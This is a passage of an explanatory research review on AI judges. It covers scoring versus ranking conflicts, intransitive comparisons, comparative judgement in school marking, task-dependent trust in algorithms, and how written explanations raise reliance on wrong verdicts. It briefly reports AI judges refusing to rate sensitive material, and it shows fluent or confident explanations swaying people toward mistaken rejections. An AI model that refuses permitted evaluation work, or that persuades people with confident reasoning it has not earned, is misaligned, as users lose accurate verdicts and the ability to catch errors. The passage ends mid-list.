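The example assumes the bias is equally strong in both formats. Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparison also amplifies it, because differences in tone stand out when two answers are side by side. Their flip rates fit either explanation, or both.

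### When a judge's scores and comparisons disagree

A judge that uses both formats can give conflicting verdicts. For example, it could give essays A and B a 4 out of 5 and C a 3, then contradict those scores when it compares the essays in pairs.

| Pair | Scores | Comparison | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 4 | A wins | Equal scores, but one essay wins |
| A and C | 4 and 3 | Tie | Different scores, but neither wins |
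| B and C | 4 and 3 | C wins | The lower-scoring essay wins |

Only the last is an outright reversal. The first could mean that A is a strong 4 and B is a weak 4.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts all three as conflicts. Across 10,800 pairs of answers, it found conflicts in 23% of the pairs judged by Llama 3.1 70B, 28% of those judged by GPT-4o and 37% of those judged by a small Llama model. Coarse scores explain some of these conflicts. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, reduced the rate from 23% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o.

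People contradict themselves in this way too. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that annotators sometimes gave the denser of two answers a higher rating but preferred the more accurate one when they compared them. They also found that models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when the evaluation used comparisons, but not when it used ratings.

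### When comparisons don't add up

A ranking judge's comparisons can also contradict each other by forming a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and two of these are circles, so a judge that picked at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time.

Wang, Song and colleagues found at least one inconsistency in 7% of four-answer sets for Llama 3.1 70B, 12% for GPT-4o and 32% for the small Llama model. Most were inconsistent ties, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. Fewer were circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An inconsistent tie isn't necessarily a mistake. If the answers have qualities of 6.0, 5.7 and 5.4, and the judge calls any difference below 0.5 a tie, A should tie with B, B should tie with C, and A should beat C.

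Comparisons can be inconsistent even when the order makes sense. Many ranking systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose a judge gives A a 73% chance of beating B, and B a 73% chance of beating C. Each probability implies a strength difference of about 1 point, so A should be about 2 points stronger than C and have an 88% chance of beating it. If the judge instead puts that chance at 60%, no set of strengths fits all three probabilities. A user who saw only the order A, B, C would not notice the inconsistency.

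Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found such inconsistencies in eight small open models. Replacing the judges' probabilities with simple wins and losses changed the rankings, which would not happen if the probabilities were consistent. Sometimes the new rankings agreed better with human ones. When Qwen2.5-7B judged the coherence of summaries, the correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

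The researchers also report an average circle rate of 44% when the models judged how engaging chatbot replies were. That figure must include something besides true circles, because six replies form 20 groups of three, and at most eight of those groups, or 40%, can be circular. The rest probably comes from pairs whose winner depended on which reply came first.

The way a tool combines comparisons also affects how closely its rankings match human ones. When Qian and colleagues ranked summaries by their average chance of winning, which is similar to the win rates in EvalAssist, the correlation with human rankings was 0.45. Fitting a Bradley–Terry scale to the same comparisons raised it to 0.49, and giving more weight to the more consistent judges raised it to 0.51.

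A judge can be consistent but inaccurate, though. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer is consistent even when the longer answer is worse. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method may leave a bias in the ranking if most of the judges share it.

### A study that recommends scoring for code

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested both formats on three programming tasks in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* and advise developers to prefer scoring. They checked a range of AI judges against two experts' ratings of 450 model outputs. For code translation, the best judge's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.81. The best accuracy for comparisons was 65%, against 33% for random guessing.

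A correlation and an accuracy rate measure different things, so these numbers don't show that scoring is better. A judge's scores can correlate well with expert ratings and still fail to separate two similar programs. The researchers also counted about a third of the pairs in the comparison test as ties, so a judge that always picked a winner could be right at most about two-thirds of the time. A fairer test would derive a winner or a tie from each pair of scores and compare the accuracy of both formats on the same pairs, as Landesberg did.

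The study also concludes that comparisons are unstable, but its figures are inconsistent. The judge with 65% accuracy supposedly gave the same verdict in both orders for only 21% of pairs. For each of the other pairs, it could be right in at most one of the two orders, which would limit its accuracy to about 61%.

### Why No More Marking switched to comparisons

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, began with scoring. *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that the company asked a model for a numerical mark for each piece of writing and compared it with the average mark from a large group of teachers. The two often agreed, but in "a significant minority of cases" they did not, and some of the model's decisions were "absolutely baffling". In one pair, the model gave the higher mark to the piece that the teachers had marked lower, and everyone who later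 reviewed the pair agreed with the teachers.

The company now asks the model which of two pieces is better. It repeats this thousands of times and combines the results into a scale from about 300 to 700. Teachers also compare some of the pieces, and the company found that the scale placed the teacher's choice higher 80–85% of the time across four large assessments. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* puts agreement between two people at about 85%, so the model agrees with teachers almost as often as they agree with each other.

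Disagreements also matter less when the scale puts two pieces close together, such as at 643 and 644. Large disagreements made up about one in a thousand judgments. No More Marking reviewed them, asked the schools to do the same, and concluded that all of them were human errors. The company's Daisy Christodoulou repeated this in Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, after an analysis of 400,000 pieces of writing. Many of the errors came from teachers marking down messy handwriting, which the model never saw because it worked from transcripts. But No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports a few smaller disagreements in which the company thinks the AI was wrong.

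This is good evidence that the new system works, although it comes from the company that sells it. It is weaker evidence that the system works because it compares pieces, since the company also went from one mark per piece to many judgments. No More Marking told a reader that teachers do 10% of the judging and see every piece twice, so each piece must appear in about 20 comparisons. AQA considers repeated judgments the biggest advantage of the method, because no single bad decision can determine the result. A fairer test would compare the new system with one that gives each piece 20 marks and averages them. Averaging might not help much if the model repeats its mistakes, and the AI systems in the Cambridge project gave similar marks when researchers asked again at different times.

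The company's method also reduces the number of comparisons needed for ranking. If each piece appears in 20 comparisons, and each comparison involves two pieces, a hundred pieces need 1,000 comparisons instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. The number of judgments then grows in proportion to the number of pieces, as it does with scoring, but ranking still takes ten times as many judgments as scoring each piece once.

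According to No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale*, exams with several questions are harder to organise because the company has to combine the results into one grade. Appeals are also awkward, because a pupil has no single decision to challenge. Christodoulou says the company can review every disagreement between a teacher and the AI, but a reader of No More Marking's blog pointed out that these disagreements are about individual comparisons.

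### How equal trust can be wrong in both directions

A developer who trusts a scoring judge and a ranking judge equally to choose between similar answers, like those in Landesberg's test, trusts scoring too much or ranking too little. In that test, ranking was right about 81% of the time and scoring about 60%. If the answers come from competitors who have learned that a confident tone wins comparisons, the developer may instead be trusting ranking too much or scoring too little. If one answer is clearly better than the other, both judges may deserve the same high trust.

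The practitioners at IBM, who gave the two formats similar trust ratings, may have run into both problems. The party invitations probably differed in tone as well as inclusiveness, so the ranking judge may have responded partly to style. The scoring judge may have given the same label to policy answers that differed in faithfulness. A practitioner could run both formats on a small sample and read the pairs on which the formats disagree. Agreement would not guarantee that the judgments are right, because the same bias can affect both formats.

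## Does the kind of task change how much people trust an AI's judgment?

People's willingness to use AI depends a lot on the task. Many who would consider an algorithm's advice about money want a human's advice about dating. However, most research on this compares an AI with a human, and little of it concerns AI that judges the quality of work. It suggests which tasks might matter for an AI judge but doesn't directly contradict the EvalAssist experiment, where trust did not differ significantly between summaries, emails and policy answers.

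### Dating advice and financial advice

In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments on when consumers trust algorithms. In one, they ran four Facebook ads offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm, and measured how many people clicked.

| Advice | Human's ad | Algorithm's ad |
|---|---|---|
| Dating | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.8% | 1.6% |

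The human's dating ad had about four times the click rate of the algorithm's, while the two finance ads did about equally well. The researchers attribute this to how objective each task seems. They call a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. Consumers tend to think machines share human logic but lack emotion and intuition, so they expect machines to do worse at subjective tasks.

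Dating and finance differ in many other ways, so a better test keeps the task the same and changes only its description. Castelo and colleagues did this with predictions of a stock index. They told some participants that stock prices depend on numerical indicators and others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Participants' reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions.

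In a second Facebook experiment, reported in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), an ad for an algorithm's dating advice attracted more clicks when it said that studies favour using objective data to choose a partner.

If the same applies to AI judges, people should trust a judge more to check an answer against a policy document than to pick the most likeable summary. They might also trust it more if it made the task look more measurable, for example by dividing "good writing" into five numerical sub-scores, even if this didn't make it more accurate. But these experiments are only an indirect guide, because a person who clicks on an ad hasn't seen any advice yet, whereas the user of an AI judge can read its verdicts and check some of them.

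### When people prefer AI to a human

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in 93 contexts, such as diagnosing cancer and screening job applicants. For each context, coders rated whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether people feel the task calls for personal treatment.

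Qin and colleagues predicted that people would prefer AI only where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. As predicted, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations in those contexts and humans by 0.50 in the rest. The supplement also gives results for four groups of contexts with eight outliers removed.

| How people see the task | Average preference for AI (d) | Range for a new study |
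|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

A negative number means people preferred a human. The last column gives an 80% prediction interval, which should contain the true effect in about four out of five similar new studies. The intervals are wide, and three of the four include zero. Even in the group most favourable to AI, a new study could easily find a slight preference for humans, so the two ratings are a poor guide to any particular task.

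According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, although it does these at least as well as people, because they want the diagnosis or recommendation to fit them personally. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), co-author Jackson Lu says people want to see themselves as unique and feel that AI can't grasp their situation.

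The people who use an AI judge and the people it judges may trust it differently, because the same task can seem impersonal to one group and personal to the other. MIT Sloan gives the example of software that ranks résumés. A recruiter may see this as impersonal sorting that AI does better than people, while an applicant may feel that a job application is very personal. A teacher with 30 essays to grade and a pupil who wrote one could disagree for the same reason. Evidence about whether users trust an AI judge therefore doesn't show whether the people it judges trust it.

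Qin and colleagues also tested explanations closer to Castelo and colleagues' explanation. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each context involved. Neither rating helped predict in which contexts people would prefer AI. For example, when AI seemed less capable than humans, people preferred humans by about half a standard deviation whether the task was highly emotional (−0.50) or not (−0.53).

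This counts against the idea that people simply trust AI with logic and distrust it with feelings. It is still compatible with the mechanism Castelo and colleagues propose, in which a task's objectivity matters because it changes how effective people expect the algorithm to be. The coders also rated something slightly different from objectivity. Diagnosing an illness takes a lot of logical reasoning, but a patient may still see it as a matter of interpretation.

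The meta-analysis includes no articles from after 2022, so it provides little evidence about people who have since used chatbots every day. Opinions of what AI can do have probably changed, which can move a task from one row of the table to another. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) also argue that resistance to AI changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Their own meta-analysis of 440 results found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which varied with the domain and with what researchers called the AI. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies, so the task may affect people who use an AI judge at work less than these averages suggest.

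### Pay and framing can change reliance on the same task

Reliance can also change while the task stays the same. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024), Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues had almost 1,500 people estimate prices of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament. Most also received an algorithm's estimate. The researchers told some of them that the algorithm was an ordinary AI and others that it also drew on human expertise.

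The participants who received advice made an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own. The weight they gave the advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (algorithm's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first says €60, sees an estimate of €100 and changes their answer to €80 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Paying participants for accuracy raised the average weight by roughly 0.1, and the tournament raised it slightly less. Mentioning human expertise also increased reliance, mainly among participants with fixed pay.

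This experiment shows that incentives can change how much people rely on an algorithm. Everyone did the same task, so it doesn't show that the type of task affects trust, and the algorithm predicted prices rather than assessing anyone's work. The finding is still relevant to the EvalAssist experiment, where the practitioners at IBM had nothing obvious at stake in any of their tasks. In real work, a wrong verdict on a policy answer might matter much more than one on a party invitation, which could lead people to treat the two verdicts differently.

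Participants relied more on the algorithm when they had financial incentives, but this did not significantly reduce the errors in their final estimates, even though the algorithm's estimates were much better than most participants' own. The researchers suspect that variation in people's first estimates, and in how much weight they gave the advice, hid any improvement.

### The same kinds of AI support on puzzles and logic questions

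Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, come closer to testing whether people can tell when an AI is wrong on different tasks. They gave students visual puzzles or questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. For each puzzle, students had to choose the panel that completed a pattern of shapes, and for the LSAT questions, they had to work out what follows from a written argument.

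The puzzle study had 100 participants and the LSAT study had 80, both split into groups of 20. One group in the puzzle study worked without AI. In both studies, one group saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model or the AI's probability for each option. The puzzle study also tested a heatmap of the parts of the image that affected the AI's answer, and the LSAT study tested explanations written by people. Everyone answered ten questions, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

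| Task and support | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 3.95 |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 4.54 |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.45 |
| LSAT, human explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.80 |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 4.00 |

Participants who saw a model's explanation corrected almost half of the AI's mistakes on the LSAT but fewer than one in six on the puzzles. On the LSAT, they answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 48.5% for participants who saw only its answer. On the puzzles, participants who saw the model's explanations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the answer.

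An earlier study with 27 students fits the puzzle result. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation or heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then hardly changed on the third attempt, at 48.8%. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

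Cohen and colleagues suggest that the LSAT explanations helped more because the questions were also in words. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument itself, but has to translate a sentence about a puzzle into shapes and positions. If this is right, an AI judge's written reasons should be easier to check when it reviews an essay than when it reviews a diagram or a web page layout.

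The gap between 16.2% and 47.5% probably exaggerates the effect of the task, though. The researchers counted a recovery only if the participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and then found the correct one. The puzzles had eight options and the LSAT questions had four, so someone who rejected a wrong answer and guessed among the rest would be right one time in seven on a puzzle but one time in three on the LSAT. Participants equally good at noticing the AI's mistakes would therefore recover less often on the puzzles. The puzzles were also very hard, since people without AI solved only 24.6% of them. The LSAT questions may have been easier, but that study had no group without AI to show how hard they were.

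The explanations also differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles and was prompted to give a few lines of logic behind the best choice. ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions and was prompted to give a sentence or two about every option. Only an explanation that covers all four options gives readers a chance to see that a rejected one is better. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the task from those of the model, the explanations and the probabilities.

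Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of support in either study. On the puzzles, this could mean that participants didn't notice how rarely they caught mistakes when they had the model's explanations. But the differences in recovery there weren't significant either (p = 0.055), and the groups were small. For two separate groups of n people, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is about

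d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

With groups of 20, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. The researchers did not test whether trust differed between the puzzles and the LSAT. When participants saw a model's explanation, average trust was half a point higher on the LSAT than on the puzzles, but the participants, models and questions all differed.

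### Judges are better at some tasks than others

It would be appropriate to trust AI judges equally on every task if they were equally accurate at all of them. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) had 11 models judge items from 20 collections of text that people had already rated. The models are now well out of date, but the tests cover an unusually wide range of tasks.

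GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.82 for step-by-step solutions to school maths problems, 0.35 for SummEval's news summaries, and 0.26 for replies in conversations about general topics. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often as chance would predict on a test of medical safety, and less often than that on a collection of conversations that people had rated for safety.

Some of the low scores come from models that refused to judge sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a verdict. The researchers replaced these missing verdicts with random ones, which pulls agreement towards chance. The random verdicts can't fully explain why GPT-4o did worse than chance. People also disagreed a lot about the safety of those conversations, so models had little consensus to match.

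An AI judge can do well on a task that sounds subjective. GPT-4o's ratings of recipes had a correlation of 0.78 with the combined human ratings, compared with 0.65 for individual people's ratings. Someone who distrusted GPT-4o's ratings because cooking is a matter of taste would have been too sceptical, at least if the goal was to predict how a group of people would rate the recipes.

People could trust an AI's judgment too much when a task sounds factual but requires expertise. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to questions in their fields. The experts agreed with AI judges on the better answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with 50% expected by chance. How bad this is depends on how often two dietitians or two psychologists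 agree with each other. With only 25 questions in each field, the four-point gap doesn't show that mental health is harder to judge.

Szymanski and colleagues point out that an ordinary user may not notice inaccurate dietary advice or know the latest clinical guidelines. Such a user is unlikely to catch the judge's mistakes. Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model they compared agreed more with non-experts than with experts when giving graded ratings. They speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter standards. If they are right, non-experts could find a judge's verdicts more convincing than experts do, despite being less able to check them.

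AI accuracy also differed widely between tasks in newer tests. The AI judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested were nearly always right when they could see a verified solution, while the AI marks in the University of Cambridge project often put essays in the wrong degree band. These results aren't directly comparable, since one task had two possible verdicts and the other had several bands. The Cambridge results also varied widely between universities, so a teacher can't decide how far to trust AI marks just from knowing that the task is essay marking. The local marking standard and the quality of the essays may matter as much as the type of task.

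### Why might trust have been similar across the EvalAssist tasks?

The EvalAssist tasks were much more alike than dating and finance are. In all three, a language model judged short office texts, none of which concerned the participant's health, career or private life. If people want personal treatment mainly when a decision is about them, participants would have had little need for it in any of the tasks.

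Even so, judging the policy answers was a more objective task than judging the summaries, and participants noticed a difference, finding the summaries more demanding. Castelo and colleagues' theory would predict more trust in the AI that judged the policy answers. The similarity of the tasks may explain a small difference in trust, but not the lack of any difference.

The participants' own criteria could have narrowed the gap. Choosing the best summary seems subjective, but a user who decides that it should be a fifth as long as the article gives the judge something to measure and has it apply the user's own standard. This might make the task seem more objective and the judge less impersonal, and both changes should increase trust, according to the research on consumers. Refining the criteria would then have increased trust most on the tasks where participants trusted the judge least at first.

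Experience with AI may have mattered too. In a survey of 327 people, *Decoding algorithm appreciation* found that people more familiar with algorithms trusted them more, while familiarity with the task made no significant difference. The IBM practitioners were experienced evaluators, so they may have judged the tool by its past performance, whatever the task. A parent who had never used an AI judge might rely much more on a general impression of what machines are good at. But the survey can't show that familiarity causes trust, since people who trust algorithms probably use them more.

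The simplest explanation is that 15 people were too few to detect a difference. In the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, the contexts most favourable to AI differed from the rest by 0.77 standard deviations (0.27 + 0.50), which is the gap between tasks such as predicting sales and tasks such as therapy. The EvalAssist experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large between two tasks rated by the same people, if the two ratings have a correlation of about 0.5. If the gap between summaries and policy answers were half as large, the chance would be only about 30%.

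This comparison is rough because the meta-analysis measured whether people preferred AI to a human, while the EvalAssist survey asked only about trust in the AI. Someone could rate their trust in an AI judge 4 out of 5 for both emails and policy answers but still want a colleague to check only the emails, and the survey would not show that preference.

A larger experiment could separate these explanations by including more varied tasks, such as checking a calculation, marking a poem and comparing dietary advice. Half the participants would write their own criteria and half would receive fixed ones. If trust differed between tasks only among those given fixed criteria, control over the criteria would probably explain the similar ratings. Collecting expert verdicts beforehand would also show whether participants trusted the judge more on the tasks where it was more accurate.

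## Do written explanations make people follow a verdict even when it is wrong?

Written explanations can make people follow wrong verdicts, mainly when readers can't quickly check the reasons. The best evidence about an AI judge comes from a startup competition. Compared with screeners who saw only the judge's verdicts, those who also read its reasons turned down more of the applications it had rejected, but they didn't choose better ones. Experiments with other kinds of AI answers also suggest that explanations increase reliance, but their results differ on how much of the increase is reliance on wrong answers.

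### Screening startups with and without the judge's reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that finds funding for startups tackling social problems. Solve's 2024 health challenge received 531 applications. Staff usually reject about half of all applications before outside judges see the rest, and they wanted help with this first screening. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 of the applications. Of these screeners, 72 were Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and most of the others were students.

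An application must meet all five of Solve's criteria. Solve's regular screeners regard three as objective: whether the product has reached the prototype stage, addresses the challenge, and uses technology. They regard the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4 assessed each application separately against one criterion at a time, so it was a scoring judge. It wrote about 200 words of reasons and estimated how likely the application was to meet the criterion. The researchers counted any estimate below 75% as a fail. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it to fit Solve's aim of screening out more than half of the applications. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 applications.

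The three conditions were no AI, GPT-4's verdicts alone, and GPT-4's verdicts with explanations. Each person screened some applications under one condition and others under a second. They had two and a half minutes per application, on a timer, and made 3,002 decisions in total.

| | No AI | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 passed the application | 78% | 88% | 88% |
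| Agreement when GPT-4 failed it | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Applications that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Screeners without AI never saw GPT-4's verdicts, so their 54% is how often they happened to agree with them. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. This probably means percentage points, since a rise from 54% to 73% is 19 points but a relative increase of 35%.

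Most of the change came from seeing a verdict at all. Adding an explanation raised agreement by only two more points, and all of that increase came from rejections. Screeners working alone were lenient and already agreed with most of GPT-4's passes, so there was much more room for its rejections to change their minds.

### Explanations mattered most for subjective rejections

The effect of the explanations depended on why GPT-4 had rejected an application. The table shows how often screeners rejected it too.

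| GPT-4's grounds for rejection | No AI | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

When the AI judged on objective criteria, adding reasons to its verdict made no significant difference to how often screeners followed it (p = 0.689). When it rejected something on subjective criteria, an explanation increased the share of rejections that screeners followed by about 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). Experts and non-experts responded to these subjective rejections in much the same way, so knowing the field did not protect screeners from the explanation's added influence.

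This result fits poorly with the idea that people distrust AI on matters of opinion. Screeners working alone rarely shared GPT-4's subjective objections, but more than half of the decisions agreed with GPT-4 once people had read its reasons. Screeners can check an application for a prototype themselves, but "good enough to be worth a reviewer's time" has no fixed meaning, and the explanation gives them one.

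The comparison covers only the 28 applications that GPT-4 rejected, though. The percentages imply that roughly 11 failed on objective grounds and 17 on subjective ones. The screeners made hundreds of decisions about the same 17 applications, which is good evidence of how these screeners responded to those applications but weaker evidence about subjective judgments in general.

### Did the screeners choose better applications?

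Following the AI's verdicts more often improves screening if the extra rejections are correct. To check this, the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with quality ratings from outside judges. Every version of the paper concludes that adding explanations to the verdicts did not improve decisions, but the versions differ on whether verdicts with explanations were better than no AI. The 2025 version reports that screeners made better decisions with AI verdicts than without AI, whether or not the verdicts were explained. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a revised version in which verdicts alone improved decision quality and verdicts with explanations did not.

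In *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast from the French business school ESSEC, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, describes applications that GPT-4 rejected but experts later rated highly. Screeners who saw only the verdict overrode these mistakes 80% of the time, while those who also read the explanation did so only 40% of the time. The explanation therefore tripled the rate at which people wrongly rejected good applications, from 20% to 60%.

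The 40-point rise in agreement with mistaken rejections probably comes from only a handful of applications. Across all 28 rejections, explanations raised agreement by about five points. Both figures can be right only if few of the rejections were mistaken, or if explanations also made people less likely to follow some sound ones. The 2025 version contains a more cautious claim than the podcast, that explanations "may" increase the rejection of unconventional applications with high potential.

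Even a few such mistakes matter in a competition because a rejected application gets no later review, whereas outside judges can still turn down one that passes by mistake. Solve normally guards against this by having two people screen each application independently, but that safeguard weakens if both read the same explanation. At Ayoubi's rates, the chance that two separate screeners would both reject a good application rises from 4% (0.2 × 0.2) to 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

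### More reliance, but no more accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of an explanation matters, using a larger sample of 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a student had passed a course, and the other half predicted whether a person in a census earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a short table of facts about the person. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. GPT-4o was correct about two-thirds of the time for the students and about three-quarters of the time for the census.

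People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = 0.03). A somewhat persuasive explanation had a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant. An extremely persuasive one had less effect, and the overselling seems to have put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). These results did not match the researchers' prediction that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy.

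It may seem odd that people could follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose a share p of an AI's verdicts is right, and an explanation raises acceptance by r percentage points for right verdicts and w points for wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, such as pass and fail, the user's accuracy changes by

change in accuracy = p × r − (1 − p) × w

If 70% of the AI's verdicts are right (p = 0.7) and an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts by five points, users' accuracy improves by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, which is easy to miss in an experiment. If acceptance rises by two points for right verdicts and ten for wrong ones, accuracy falls by 1.6 points. Overall reliance still rises by 4.4 points, so someone who measured only reliance might think the explanation had worked.

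Marusich and colleagues found that explanations raised people's reliance on an AI's wrong predictions as much as on its right ones, and sometimes more. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm it. Their participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could notice the AI's mistakes, but few users of an AI judge get such feedback.

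### Four kinds of explanation for exam answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that people would find hard to check. They showed high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

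The study split its 125 participants evenly between five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the full reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups read explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. One of these groups got arguments for the answer, and the other got arguments both for and against it.

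| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. With the reasoning traces, false trust fell because people accepted more right answers, but over-reliance stayed the same.

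In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left the acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they helped people tell the two apart. Only one-sided explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers, by less than four points. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to those participants' limited knowledge. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increase false trust.

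The experiment also cannot establish that arguing both sides reduces over-reliance. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups had to be around 14 points to be significant, even if every judgment had come from a different person. Two-sided explanations had a seven-point advantage over no explanation, which could easily be chance.

Claims about persuasive explanations have gone further than the data elsewhere too. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) says that Cohen and colleagues first titled their study of puzzles and law-school questions "The Persuasion Paradox". According to the article, a revision dropped the word "persuasion" and reports no significant differences in error recovery on the puzzles.

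The helpfulness ratings in the last column are more worrying. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided case, which a different model had written afterwards, and the lowest to the trace DeepSeek R1 had generated. They also accepted the most wrong answers when shown the one-sided case. So the fact that the IBM practitioners rated scoring explanations as more helpful than ranking ones is not evidence that scoring explanations helped them catch mistakes.

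### Correct reasons and confident wording both raise trust

People respond somewhat to the quality of an explanation. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the reasoning*, had 68 people verify factual claims with a language model's help. The researchers varied whether the model's reasoning was correct, whether it expressed certainty or doubt, and whether it appeared at once, after a delay or only on request.

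Correct reasoning and expressions of certainty increased users' trust, confidence and adoption of the AI's advice, while expressions of doubt reduced all three. The way the interface revealed the reasoning had no significant effect.

The effect of correctness suggests readers noticed at least some of the bad reasoning. The effect of certainty is more troubling, because a model can write "this is certainly true" about a false claim. Confident wording helps readers only if the model uses it mainly when it is right.

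The result for presentation is also relevant to EvalAssist, where participants had to open pop-ups to read the ranking judge's explanations. If people trust an answer equally whether its reasons are visible or a click away, the pop-ups may have affected trust less than they affected the helpfulness ratings. This inference is tentative because only 68 people took part and opening the EvalAssist pop-ups took more work than revealing a single explanation.

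### Why fluent reasons can replace a check

People may treat a good explanation as evidence that the verdict is right, which would explain these results. For example, a screener might have two and a half minutes to review an application that GPT-4 has rejected as too weak.

1. To check the verdict properly, the screener has to read the application and decide whether it is good enough.
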